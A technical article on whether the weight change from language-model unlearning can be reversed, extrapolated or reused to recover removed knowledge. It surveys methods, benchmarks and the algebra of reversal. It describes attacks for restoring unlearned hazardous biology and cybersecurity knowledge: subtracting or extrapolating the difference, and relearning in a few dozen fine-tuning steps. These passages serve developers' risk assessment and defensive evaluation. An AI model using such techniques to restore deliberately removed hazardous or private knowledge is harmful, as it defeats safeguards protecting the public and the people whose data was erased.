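# Testing whether the weight change from unlearning can be reversed to recover removed knowledge

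## Unlearning, weight differences and the ways to reuse them

Machine unlearning is a family of techniques for removing the influence of chosen data from a trained model. Applying one to a language model produces a second model that is similar in most respects but no longer reproduces, for example, a private person's details or the text of a novel. Each model is a list of numbers, and the two lists have the same length, so anyone who has both can subtract one from the other to get the exact change in each number. They could then use the difference to try to restore the removed knowledge, strengthen it past its former level, transfer it to another model, or work out what the deleted data were. A developer who plans to publish an unlearned model, or a small file that turns an ordinary model into an unlearned one, needs to know which of these attempts would work.

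A language model takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its weights are the numbers that determine how it computes those probabilities. Training adjusts the weights by gradient descent, which repeatedly measures the loss and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The loss is high when the model gives the true next token a low probability. Fine-tuning is a later, much shorter round of the same procedure on a narrower set of text. Most unlearning methods use fine-tuning to try to remove knowledge from the model.

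### What developers remove, and how

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people ask an organisation to erase their personal data. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, list this right among the reasons for unlearning, along with copyright disputes such as the New York Times's suit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, want to remove hazardous knowledge to keep models from helping anyone build a biological or chemical weapon or attack computer systems. They recommend unlearning chiefly to companies that keep their weights private and sell access to the model, which is a less demanding test of unlearning than publishing the weights or a change to them.

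The developer assembles a forget set, which contains the data whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. The forget set need not come from the training data. Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning in Generative AI* that for a generative model, the forget set can be any collection of unwanted outputs. Li and colleagues use biology papers as a sample of a whole field of knowledge.

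The most direct way to unlearn is to train a new model from scratch on the retain set alone. Researchers call this exact unlearning, and they judge methods that use less compute by how closely their results match the retrained model's. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) note in *MUSE* that retraining takes too much compute to be practical for large models, especially when deletion requests keep arriving.

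Methods that need less compute are called approximate unlearning. One of them, gradient ascent, changes the weights to raise the loss on the forget set. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, traced its main defect to the lack of a limit on how far the loss can rise. Each step can change the model's output by a constant amount even after the model has stopped giving the unwanted answer, and the model soon produces gibberish.

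Their replacement, negative preference optimization (NPO), minimises the average over the forget set of

(2/β) · log(1 + (p/p_o)^β),

where p is the probability that the changing model gives to a forget-set answer, p_o is the probability that the original gave to it, and β is a positive constant. As p falls far below p_o, the ratio approaches zero, the loss flattens and the push on the weights fades. Zhang and colleagues proved, for a simplified model, that the slide towards collapse is exponentially slower than under gradient ascent.

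Redirection methods train a model's weights to change its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes at each layer for a given input. RMU (Li and colleagues) trains the weights so that forget-set inputs produce disturbed activations at a chosen layer, while a penalty keeps the activations for harmless text close to their original values. LUNAR, from *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025), uses a more deliberately chosen target, the activations for prompts that the model already declines to answer. As *TULIP* (2026) explains, LUNAR subtracts the average forget-set activation from the average over those prompts, then trains the weights to shift forget-set activations by a multiple of that difference.

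Ren and colleagues classify gradient ascent and NPO as attempts to remove knowledge, and redirection as suppression, in which the model behaves as though the knowledge were gone but may still encode it. They also report evidence that methods meant to remove knowledge often only suppress it. If so, an unlearned model may still contain most of the information needed to reverse the unlearning, and the weight change may block access to the knowledge more than it deletes it.

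### Task arithmetic

One more method, negation, starts from the weight difference itself. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, fine-tuned a model on some task and subtracted the starting weights from the finished ones, number by number. They called the result a task vector:

τ = θ_ft − θ_pre,

with θ_pre for the weights before fine-tuning and θ_ft for the weights after. Adding sτ to a model's weights, where s is a number chosen on held-out data, should make the model better at the task. Subtracting sτ should make it worse. To unlearn by negation, a developer therefore does something that looks perverse at first: train the original model further on the forget set, producing a memorisation model that knows the material better than before, compute τ, and take it away from the original.

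Their best-known forgetting experiment concerned toxic language. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on internet comments with high toxicity ratings, and an automatic classifier then flagged 57% of the model's outputs as toxic, compared with 4.8% for the original model. Subtracting the task vector from the original model lowered its rate to 0.8% in a sample of one thousand outputs. Perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of prediction error, rose only slightly, from 16.4 to 16.9. A random vector of the same size left toxicity at 4.8%, which is good evidence that the direction of the change, not its size, reduced the toxicity. Gradient ascent reduced toxicity to zero but raised perplexity above ten billion.

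That result came from a small model of an older generation, and it has not held up consistently. In *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025), plain negation on Meta's Llama-2-7B did not reduce toxicity effectively without harming reasoning and general knowledge. In *NegMerge*, Kim, Han and Choe (2025) found that image classifiers' accuracy on the forget set after negation varied by up to 15 percentage points depending on the fine-tuning settings. In *UNMERGE*, Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026) use the model's own activations to estimate the part to subtract, so they do not need the memorisation model.

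Task arithmetic needs models with identical architectures because it pairs each weight with its counterpart. Ilharco and colleagues also applied it only to models derived from the same pretrained weights.

### The unlearning difference and four uses for it

The same subtraction works on any unlearned model, whatever method produced it. Write θ_o for the original model and θ_u for the unlearned one. The unlearning difference is

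δ = θ_u − θ_o,

and it defines a straight line of models,

θ(λ) = θ_o + λδ,

with one model for every value of the multiplier λ. Take a single weight that stood at 0.80 before unlearning and 0.74 after it, so that its entry in δ is −0.06:

| Multiplier λ | Value of the weight | Position on the line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | unlearned model |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | half of δ subtracted |
| 0 | 0.80 | original model, all of δ subtracted |
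| −0.5 | 0.83 | extrapolation |
| −1 | 0.86 | extrapolation, as far past the original as unlearning went the other way |

Subtracting δ from the unlearned model moves the coefficient on δ from 1 down to 0. Subtracting all of δ recovers the original model by definition (θ_u − δ = θ_o), and this holds for NPO, RMU and even exact unlearning. Experiments are informative when the holder has only part of δ, or a rounded or estimated copy of it, or wants to know how much of δ must be subtracted before the knowledge returns.

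Extrapolation covers all values of λ below 0. If the developer unlearned by negation, then δ = −sτ, so the line passes exactly through the memorisation model at λ = −1/s. For other methods, the outcome depends on how the reversed update affects the model, which can only be determined by testing.

A model's behaviour need not change in proportion to the distance moved along the straight line between the original and unlearned weights. Ilharco and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which blends of two networks kept high accuracy, provided that the two shared part of their training. An approximately unlearned model meets that condition because it begins as a copy of the original. If a developer instead retrains a model from random starting weights, it shares no training with the original, and averaging the two sets of weights may well produce a useless model.

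The other two uses move off the line. In transfer, the holder adds or subtracts δ on a model other than the one it came from, for instance a chat assistant that another company built on the same base. Weight differences carry over to some extent. Ilharco and colleagues took task vectors from 427 compatible public models, tried adding them to text classifiers they had already fine-tuned, and kept the best match for each classifier. Even with that many candidates, average accuracy on four tasks rose only from 78.1% to 78.6%.

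Data reconstruction treats δ as evidence about the forget set. The reason to expect anything there lies in the arithmetic of training. Suppose that a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. One step of plain gradient descent on one example changes W by

ΔW = −η g xᵀ,

where η is the step size and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. Every row of ΔW is then a multiple of x, so the change exposes the layer's input up to scale. Tang and colleagues build on the general form of this fact: a layer's accumulated update lies, approximately, in the space that its training inputs span. Their purpose is to unlearn, and they reconstruct no data. Real unlearning also sums thousands of such steps over many examples, often with an optimiser that rescales each entry, and from the sum alone it is far from obvious how to get the individual inputs back.

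### Adapters

Developers often fine-tune without touching most of a model. In the technique that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced, the original matrix W₀ stays frozen and training learns only a correction, which is the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA.

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where the rank r is small. For a square matrix of width 12,288, the width of GPT-3, a full correction would need about 151 million numbers. With r = 4, B and A together hold 98,304. Hu and colleagues cut the file stored for each fine-tuned version of GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, partly by using a low rank and partly by adapting only some of the matrices.

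Such a file is called an adapter, and unlearning can also produce one, as in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024). In the standard design, BA starts at zero, so after training it is the whole of δ in compact form, up to a fixed scaling factor. Someone who has the adapter therefore doesn't need to subtract one model from another to get δ. Hu and colleagues list it as an advantage that a developer who has merged an adapter into the weights can recover W₀ by subtracting BA, then add a different adapter for the next task.

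### Three benchmarks

Most of the evidence on reversal comes as scores on three public tests, which measure quite different things.

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) models the case of a private person about whom little has been written. It contains 200 fictitious authors, invented with the help of GPT-4, and 20 question-and-answer pairs about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs, and this model counts as the original. The task is then to unlearn 1, 5 or 10% of the authors, who make up the forget set. Model utility is the harmonic mean of nine measurements on the remaining authors, real authors and general facts, so a single very low result pulls the score down sharply. To measure forget quality, evaluators compare the probability of wrong answers with that of a correct one for each forget-set question. Forget quality is the p-value from a statistical test of whether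 the resulting ratios could come from a model that never saw the forget set. A high value means that the test cannot distinguish the unlearned model from such a model. A low value may occur because knowledge remains or because the unlearning overshot, so a fall in forget quality does not by itself prove recovery. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as the de facto testbed for language models.

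MUSE uses real text, with BBC news articles in one half and the Harry Potter books in the other. It assesses six properties, three of which bear on recovery. VerbMem gives the model the opening of a passage and scores the overlap between its continuation and the true one. KnowMem scores answers to questions about the text. PrivLeak measures how easily an outsider could detect that the forget set had been in the training data, relative to a model retrained without it. Zero is ideal, a large negative value means too little unlearning, and a large positive value means too much. The retrained model is also the reference for the other two scores. On news, it scores 20.8 for VerbMem and 33.1 for KnowMem without having seen the articles, compared with 58.4 and 63.9 for the original model. Gradient ascent damages the model so badly that it scores 0 on both, and also 0 on questions about the retain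 set.

Lee and colleagues call negation especially effective in their introduction, but in their results on this test it leaves VerbMem on news at 57.2 and KnowMem at 66.2, and it only lowers VerbMem on books from 99.8 to 99.7. If someone had subtracted δ from that model and found the text intact, the result would not be evidence of recovery, because negation had not removed the text.

WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, measures accuracy on 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. Zephyr-7B, an open model, began at 65.5% on the biosecurity questions, and Li and colleagues brought it close to chance. The model had learned this knowledge in its general training, whereas researchers added the knowledge in TOFU and MUSE through a short fine-tuning run just before removing it.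 A reversal result on one kind of knowledge may therefore not hold for the other. Li and colleagues say a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but a high score does not establish danger, since the model may be unable to combine the facts. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still uses the biosecurity and cybersecurity questions, with RMU as the comparison, but tests only Zephyr-7B and Phi-1.5B, two small models from 2023.

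## What an outsider holds, and what to compare the results with

Before testing any reversal, the developer should list all the weights, adapters and logs that outsiders have now or will have after the release. An outsider can recover the original model by combining the unlearning difference with some of these files, while the difference is almost worthless when combined with others. For most combinations, a line of algebra shows which case applies.

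### What outsiders can obtain

In the table, τ is a weight change from another developer's fine-tuning, θ_r is a related model before its own unlearning, and δ_r is the weight change from that unlearning.

| The outsider holds | Algebra | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned model alone | θ_u = θ_o + δ, with two unknowns | Relearning |
| Both models | δ = θ_u − θ_o | Extrapolation, transfer, data reconstruction |
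| Unlearned model and δ | θ_u − δ = θ_o | Recovery of the original, plus everything in the row above |
| Original and an unlearning adapter | θ_o + δ = θ_u | The same as with both models |
| δ and a fine-tuned copy of the unlearned model | (θ_u + τ) − δ = θ_o + τ | The original with the other developer's change on top |
| δ and a relative unlearned separately | (θ_r + δ_r) − δ = θ_r + (δ_r − δ) | A reversal as good as the match between δ_r and δ |
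| Unlearned model and saved outputs of the original | None | Clues about the forget set, and text to relearn from |

*Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) treats the first row as the normal situation, on the grounds that compliance usually obliges a company to take the original offline as soon as the unlearned model replaces it. This is reasonable for a model that people can only query, but not for weights they have already downloaded, since nobody can recall the copies. An outsider who has only the unlearned model can still fine-tune it. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) assume an attacker with neither the original nor the complete forget set, and point out that customers of a commercial fine-tuning service can also fine-tune the unlearned model without ever seeing its weights.

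The second row describes much of the published research. Zephyr-7B is a public model, and Li and colleagues also released the version they unlearned with RMU, so anyone can download both and compute δ. Subtracting δ is unnecessary because the original is already available, but the pair still contains information about the forget set. *WARP* (2025) considers an attacker who has both sets of weights, knows the unlearning algorithm and its settings, and tries to distinguish forget-set examples from examples that neither model trained on. This is called membership inference, and it may be the only harm that matters for a deleted medical record.

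In the third row, the outsider can subtract δ from θ_u to recover the original exactly, apart from rounding. This takes no training, no data and hardly any computation, so publishing θ_u and δ amounts to publishing the original in two parts. A company could do this by accident. It might merge an unlearning adapter into a private model, publish the merged weights, and later upload the adapter so that researchers can reproduce the work. Or it might send δ as a patch to customers who already run the original. The patch reveals nothing new to those customers, but anyone else who gets it can subtract it from the public unlearned model to recover the original.

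When unlearning ships as an adapter on top of the original weights, nothing needs to be reversed, because the user can simply not load the adapter. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, saved the results of eleven of their twelve unlearning methods as rank-16 adapters for models such as Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B. This is a sensible way to store research checkpoints, but as a safeguard it relies on users choosing to load the adapter, because anyone who can run the adapter also has the original model.

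The two rows about relatives differ in what remains after subtracting δ. If another company fine-tuned the published unlearned model, subtracting δ completely removes the unlearning change from the weights, but the fine-tuning was trained on top of θ_u and may not work on top of θ_o. If the relative went through its own unlearning, the remainder δ_r − δ stays in the weights, and we can only find out how much it matters by experiment.

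An outsider who has only saved outputs from the original model cannot compute the weight change. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) studies the closest case, in which an attacker can query both the original and unlearned models for their answer probabilities but knows neither the architecture nor the unlearning algorithm. Saved outputs are less useful than query access because they cover only the questions people asked while the original model was available, though they may contain the removed text word for word. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) notes that attackers who can query both models can reconstruct deleted sequences from the difference between the models' likelihoods, and that weight differences expose even more. This is a problem for regulators because a difference large enough to prove deletion to an auditor is also large enough to show an outsider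 whose data the company deleted.

### When the difference adds risk

The risk of publishing δ is whatever it lets an outsider do that they couldn't do without it. If the original model is public, subtracting δ adds no risk, because it only recovers a model the outsider can already get. Any added risk has to come from producing a model that knows more than the original did (extrapolation), from applying the same reversal to another model (transfer), or from learning about the forget set. For the developer of a public model with hazardous knowledge, the original is therefore a bigger problem than δ. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, ask researchers to release the models they unlearn so that others can test them. Subtraction adds no risk to such a release if the base model is public.

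If the developer publishes the unlearned model but withholds the original, δ needs the same protection as the original weights. An attacker gains less from δ the more of the removed knowledge they can recover from θ_u alone. A leaked δ changes little if a few minutes of fine-tuning restore nearly everything, but it is the only practical way to recover the knowledge if fine-tuning restores almost nothing.

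With δ and neither model, an outsider can restore nothing. Transfer to a model that the outsider does have, and data reconstruction, remain conceivable.

### Baselines for a reversal test

Suppose someone subtracts half of δ from an unlearned model and its score on forget-set questions rises by ten points. To interpret this gain, an evaluator needs the scores of the original model, of a retrained model, of a model with a random change of the same size, and of the unlearned model after relearning.

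The original model shows the level that full recovery would reach, but it should get the same treatment as the unlearned model. Deeb and Roger define the recovery rate as the unlearned model's accuracy after fine-tuning divided by the original's accuracy after the same fine-tuning, because practice with the question format can help both. On multiple-choice tests, this ratio can overstate recovery because it counts correct guesses. If the original scores 60% on four-option questions, a model that guesses at random has a recovery rate of 42%. A rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of 52.8%, which is 79% of the original's margin over guessing.

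A model retrained without the forget set shows what the test itself teaches. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, worked with Llama-3.2-1B and the version of TOFU that removes 10% of the authors. They measured extraction strength, which is 1 if the question alone is enough for the model to reproduce the answer and approaches 0 if the model needs almost the whole answer as a prompt. Then they fine-tuned each model on the forget and retain sets together:

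| Passes over the data | Retrained model | RMU | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 |
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 |
| 5 | 0.126 | 0.936 | 0.404 |
| 10 | 0.365 | 0.999 | 0.820 |

The retrained model had never seen these authors, so its rise to 0.365 is ordinary learning. After one pass, the gap between the RMU model's 0.461 and the retrained model's 0.068 is good evidence that the RMU model still held the answers. After ten passes, the evaluator has to discount a fair part of any score as ordinary learning. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) used a smaller sample, a tenth of the forget set, and found that the scores of a model trained only on the retain set stayed low throughout relearning.

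A retrained model rarely exists for knowledge from general training. The nearest substitute is a pair of 6.9-billion-parameter models from the Deep Ignorance project, one trained on unfiltered data and the other on data without the hazardous biology. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, fine-tuned both on WMDP's biology questions for 293 steps. On held-out questions, the unfiltered model reached 60.0% and the filtered one 45.3%. They also fine-tuned versions in which they had rescaled pairs of weight matrices without changing any output. The filtered model then reached 54.0%, while the unfiltered model, with a different rescaling, reached only 42.7%. These are averages over three runs, with standard deviations of up to about five points. Even so, the order of the two models depended on how the weights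 were scaled, so slow relearning is weak evidence that knowledge is absent. The filtered model also scored well above the 25% expected from guessing, despite being trained without the hazardous documents. This suggests that general biology and practice on the test can account for part of any rise.

Testing a random change of the same size as δ shows whether an effect is specific to δ or would follow from any disturbance that large. Ilharco and colleagues used this control for toxicity. Chen and colleagues used it on Qwen2.5-14B, adding random noise to the weights of its feed-forward layers until the total change was within 10% of the size of the change their own unlearning method makes. Accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%. Fine-tuning on harmless text then lowered it to 53.5%, so an evaluator who looked only at the change after fine-tuning would have called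 the noisy model highly resistant to relearning, even though it had unlearned nothing and so had no knowledge to restore.

The noise should also match the size of δ in each weight matrix. In the same experiments, RMU changed only three layers, so noise of the same total size spread across the whole network would fall mostly outside those layers and be a weak control.

### What relearning already recovers

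The fourth baseline matters most for the decision to publish, because an attacker with the unlearned model can always try it. Deeb and Roger designed their version to distinguish recovering removed knowledge from teaching it again. They took facts that are nearly impossible to infer from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and split them into five groups of 157. They unlearned all five groups, fine-tuned the unlearned model on four, and tested it on the fifth. A model that had never learned a set of invented birthdays scored only 31.2% after this treatment, so fine-tuning on four groups teaches little about the fifth. With Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods, including RMU, the recovery rate was at least 88% for knowledge from general training. The public RMU version of Zephyr-7B also regained most of its lost accuracy.

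The researchers had taught the model the invented birthdays shortly before removing them. The recovery rate for these birthdays stayed high with RMU but fell below 35% with the other two methods. TOFU and MUSE also use newly taught knowledge, so their results may make unlearning look harder to reverse than it is for knowledge from general training.

An attacker can recover removed knowledge from some unlearned models with a few dozen steps of fine-tuning. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B at a range of learning rates. At a typical learning rate, the RMU model's score on WMDP's biology questions rose from 26% to 63% in 30 steps, and the NPO model's rose from 28% to 62% in 40. A model trained with TAR, a method designed to resist such tampering, took 66 steps to go from 29%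 to 64%. For models like these, having δ would save an attacker only a short fine-tuning run.

Reversing the weight change would also save the attacker from having to find suitable data, which is harder in some cases than in others. Hu and colleagues made a model forget the Harry Potter books, then fine-tuned it on passages that never mention Hermione Granger, and it again gave her name as an answer. They also tried to recover the titles of invented books in TOFU. The attack succeeded more than 70% of the time against light unlearning and less often as unlearning went further. Researchers disagree about which data works. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), sentences of the same form about different people restore the forgotten facts, while text about the same people in another form does not. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports full recovery from a small number of samples related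 to the forget set, and none from unrelated samples.

An attacker trying to restore biology knowledge can draw on the public literature, but one trying to restore a private person's details usually has neither those details nor anything close to them. δ therefore probably helps an attacker more in the private case. It also restores the original model's exact memory of the private text, whereas relearning may recover only fragments.

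A few newer methods resist relearning much better. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, repeated Deeb and Roger's test on Llama-3.1-8B. They found that a model's activations on forget-set text vary mostly along a few directions, and that ordinary unlearning changes mainly those directions. Relearning often undoes more than 90% of the change there. Their method removes these directions from the unlearning objective, so the change falls on the many minor directions that relearning restores slowly. Combined with two earlier techniques, it left cybersecurity accuracy at 31.6% after relearning, and the score on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a point.

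The accuracy gap between the original model and the relearned model roughly measures how much δ would help someone who lacks the original. All figures below are WMDP accuracies in per cent.

| Experiment | Original | Unlearned | After relearning | Left for δ to add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ataee and Triantafillou: RMU, biology | 69.8 | 32.9 | 69.4 | 0.4 |
| Xiao and colleagues: RMU, cybersecurity | 57.6 | 28.7 | 54.6 | 3.0 |
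| Xiao and colleagues: their best combination, cybersecurity | 57.6 | 25.9 | 31.6 | 26.0 |
| Ataee and Triantafillou: gradient ascent, biology | 69.8 | 24.7 | 24.7 | 45.1 |

The last row is a special case, because gradient ascent had wrecked that model and nobody would publish it. The other three rows suggest that a leaked δ does more damage the better a method resists relearning, which a developer could easily miss. In the limit of exact unlearning, relearning recovers nothing that only the forget set could have taught, but θ_u − δ still returns the original model in full. For example, the method Chen and colleagues propose sets to zero about 3% of the weights in the feed-forward layers, choosing those that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. δ still contains every value removed from the model, with its sign reversed.

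The 26 points are probably an overestimate, since a more persistent attacker might relearn more. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, another method built to resist fine-tuning. After a wide enough search over learning rates and training lengths, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. Chen and colleagues found that the choice of optimiser matters just as much. In one comparison on TOFU at a fixed learning rate, the RMU model's extraction strength stayed at 0.035 with plain gradient descent and rose to 0.597 with the Adagrad optimiser. An evaluator who tries only one setting may find a large advantage for δ over relearning that is really due to poorly chosen relearning settings.

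### Repair that passes for recovery

Unlearning often damages more than the knowledge it targets. If it makes a model worse at biology in general, the model will do worse on both hazardous and harmless questions, and any treatment that restores general biology will raise both scores. Part of an apparent recovery of hazardous knowledge may therefore be a repair of general biology knowledge. This ambiguity affects relearning, transfer, and subtracting a partial or estimated δ, but not subtracting all of δ, which restores the original model by definition.

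TRIAGE, the framework of Ataee and Triantafillou, adds a third group of texts to the usual forget set and general text. This adjacent material is harmless but comes from the same field as the forget set. For WMDP, the adjacent questions cover college biology, virology and computer security. For every weight, the framework averages the squared gradient of the loss over a group of texts, which measures how strongly the loss on those texts depends on that weight. It then computes how much the whole list of averages changed between the original and the unlearned model. RMU on Llama-3.1-8B changed the list by 7.1% on the forget set, 6.0% on adjacent text and 0.2% on general text. Gradient ascent changed it by 4.2%, 6.9% and 15.3%, so its largest change was on text unrelated to the target.

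Ataee and Triantafillou then fine-tuned each unlearned model on 50 forget-set documents. Accuracies are again in per cent.

| RMU on Llama-3.1-8B | Original | Unlearned | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 69.8 | 32.9 | 69.4 |
| Adjacent biology | 77.5 | 60.0 | 77.5 |
| Hazardous cybersecurity | 44.2 | 25.9 | 44.1 |
| Adjacent computer security | 75.0 | 50.0 | 75.0 |
| General knowledge | 65.7 | 64.7 | 64.6 |

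The adjacent rows show that relearning restored harmless knowledge in the same fields as well as the target knowledge. An evaluator with only the usual two groups would conclude that it had restored only the target, because general knowledge hardly moved. For security, the adjacent score rose by 25 points and the hazardous score by 18, so repair could account for much of the rise in the hazardous score.

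For biology, the case for repair is weaker than the adjacent biology scores suggest. Those scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which implies only about 40 questions. On a fuller set of 310 biology and virology questions, the RMU model answered 188 correctly before relearning, against 199 for a model that another method had left almost unchanged. Damage of about 3.5 points can't explain the 36-point rise on the hazardous questions, so most of that rise is probably real recovery. The gap was much wider on the fuller set of 100 security questions, where the RMU model answered 58 correctly against 82.

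A badly damaged model causes the opposite error, because it looks resistant to relearning only because it can no longer answer questions. After gradient ascent, the same relearning budget did not raise accuracy on hazardous questions, and general knowledge stayed near guessing, at 28.7%. Methods that had changed almost nothing also showed almost no recovery, since they had left the knowledge in place. In these experiments, even RMU had no effect on Qwen3-32B, which scored 83.0% on hazardous biology after unlearning and 81.5% before.

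Fine-tuning that repairs a damaged model can also recover the removed knowledge. Chen and colleagues took a TOFU model whose utility had fallen to zero after gradient ascent and fine-tuned it on the retain set alone. Utility returned to 0.596, and extraction strength on the forgotten authors rose from 0.033 to 0.392. After the same fine-tuning, the retrained model's extraction strength stayed at 0.059. The damaged model therefore could not have learned the answers from the retain set, so they must have survived in its weights. Fine-tuning on harmless text can also serve as a control for a partial subtraction of δ. If it raises the forget-set score as much as the subtraction does, the outsider did not need δ.

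## Predicting the effect of reversal from the unlearning method

The unlearning method determines what reversal produces at multipliers below 0, which go past the original model. If the developer unlearned by raising the loss on the forget set, −δ works roughly like extra training on that set. If the developer negated a task vector, one of these multipliers gives a model that the developer trained to memorise the forget set. If the developer redirected activations, −δ mostly pushes them the other way, and there is no particular reason for that to add knowledge. Much of this can be worked out with algebra before running a test.

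### Gradient ascent and NPO

Write L_f for the loss on the forget set and g for its gradient at the original model. One step of gradient ascent with step size η gives

θ_u = θ_o + ηg, so δ = ηg.

Moving past the original by κ times δ (that is, λ = −κ) then gives

θ_o − κδ = θ_o − κηg,

which is exactly one step of ordinary training on the forget set, with step size κη. The outsider gets the benefit of that step without having the forget set. The one-step case is not purely a textbook device: *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a single ascent step is enough to unlearn a training point in linear models and small two-layer networks.

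How much the reversed step helps depends on its length. Near the original,

L_f(θ_o − κδ) ≈ L_f(θ_o) − κ g·δ + ½κ² δᵀHδ,

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes from place to place. With δ = ηg, the middle term is −κη‖g‖², so a small enough κ always lowers the loss. The last term grows with the square of κ. If the curvature along δ is positive, the gain peaks at κ = g·δ / δᵀHδ and has vanished at twice that value. A first-order prediction uses the middle term alone, which is why it can give the right direction and still fail for a large multiplier.

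Real unlearning takes many steps, and each one uses the gradient at the point the weights have reached by then. After two steps of ascent,

δ ≈ 2ηg + η²Hg.

Reversing δ changes the weights by −2ηg − η²Hg, whereas two steps of training on the forget set would change them by −2ηg + η²Hg. These changes differ by 2η²Hg, so reversal matches training only to first order in η.

Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025) proved the general version for fine-tuning in *On Task Vectors and Gradients*. If every step uses the whole dataset and the same step size η, the task vector after one pass is exactly −η times the gradient, and later passes add an error of order η². Their upper bound on that error grows with the square of the number of passes and with powers of the layers' combined weight norms, so it is probably too loose to help with a deep language model. Their experiments on image classifiers are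 more useful. The gradients from the first five passes kept a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the gradient from the first, so the direction changed little.

This is less reassuring for gradient ascent. Fine-tuning on a new task begins with a high loss and steep gradients, which shrink as the model learns. Unlearning begins with a model that may already fit the forget set very well, so the gradient starts small and grows as the loss rises. In Zhang and colleagues' example of a linear classifier, the gradient for one item is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the answer to be forgotten. An answer with p = 0.98 contributes 0.02 units to the first step and almost 1 unit to each step after the model has forgotten it. Most of δ then comes from late steps, taken at weights far from the original. Zhang and colleagues also proved, for logistic regression on nearly unrelated examples,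 that the distance the weights travel grows in proportion to the number of steps, so after a long run δ is mostly overshoot. Reversing a small multiple of δ may still work as training, but λ = −1 could well wreck the model.

The same curvature terms also affect the models between the original and the unlearned one. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) shows that shrinking a finished weight change is not equivalent to training with a smaller step size, because a smaller step size also weakens the effect of early steps on later ones. The model at λ = 0.5 therefore differs from the one that unlearning with a smaller step size would have produced.

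Most language-model unlearning uses Adam or a variant, which divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradient. Adam's first step therefore moves every weight by about η in the direction of the gradient's sign. For that step, g·δ equals η times the sum of the absolute values of g's entries. This is still positive, so a short reversed step still lowers the forget-set loss, though no longer in the direction of steepest descent.

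NPO multiplies each example's ascent gradient by a factor

2p^β / (p^β + p_o^β).

At the original model, p equals p_o and the factor is 1, so the first NPO step is a gradient-ascent step. With β = 1, the factor falls to 0.18 for an answer whose probability has dropped tenfold. In the logistic model, the distance travelled grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. NPO's δ should therefore contain much less overshoot and relatively more of the contribution from examples that the model was slow to forget. This makes it a better candidate for a reversal that adds knowledge.

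Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*, computed two weight changes from the same original model, one from NPO and one from training the model to memorise the forget set. The two changes pointed in almost opposite directions, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence in a space with billions of dimensions. This is some direct evidence that reversing the NPO change moves the weights in roughly the same direction as memorisation training, but it doesn't establish how the model behaves afterwards.

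### What a retain-set term changes

Developers usually add a term that protects the retain set. Suppose they minimise −L_f + wL_r, where L_r is the loss on the retain set, g_r its gradient and w a positive weight. One step gives

δ = η(g − w g_r),

so −δ lowers the loss on the forget set and raises it on the retain set. The side effect is small at first if the original already fits the retain set, because g_r is then close to zero.

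Other developers penalise any change in the model's predictions on retain-set text, measured by the KL divergence from the original's predictions. This penalty has zero gradient at the original. Nearby, for a weight change d, it is approximately (w/2) dᵀFd, where the matrix F (the Fisher information) records how strongly each direction affects those predictions. If F is invertible, minimising −g·d + (w/2) dᵀFd gives

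δ ≈ (1/w) F⁻¹g.

The inverse scales down the directions that matter most for the retain set. The penalty is the same for −d as for d, so any protection the developer built into the unlearning also applies to a reversal of similar length. If an outsider extrapolates a carefully made δ, the resulting model should keep about as much general ability as the unlearned model had.

*Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021) describes an older family of methods with a similar form, which replace a data point with a corrected one. The first-order update follows the difference between the gradients for the two points. The second-order update multiplies that difference by the inverse Hessian and requires a strictly convex loss. Reversing either update would train the model on the old data point and away from the correction. The second-order version is mainly relevant to small models because the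 Hessian of a large language model is too big to compute.

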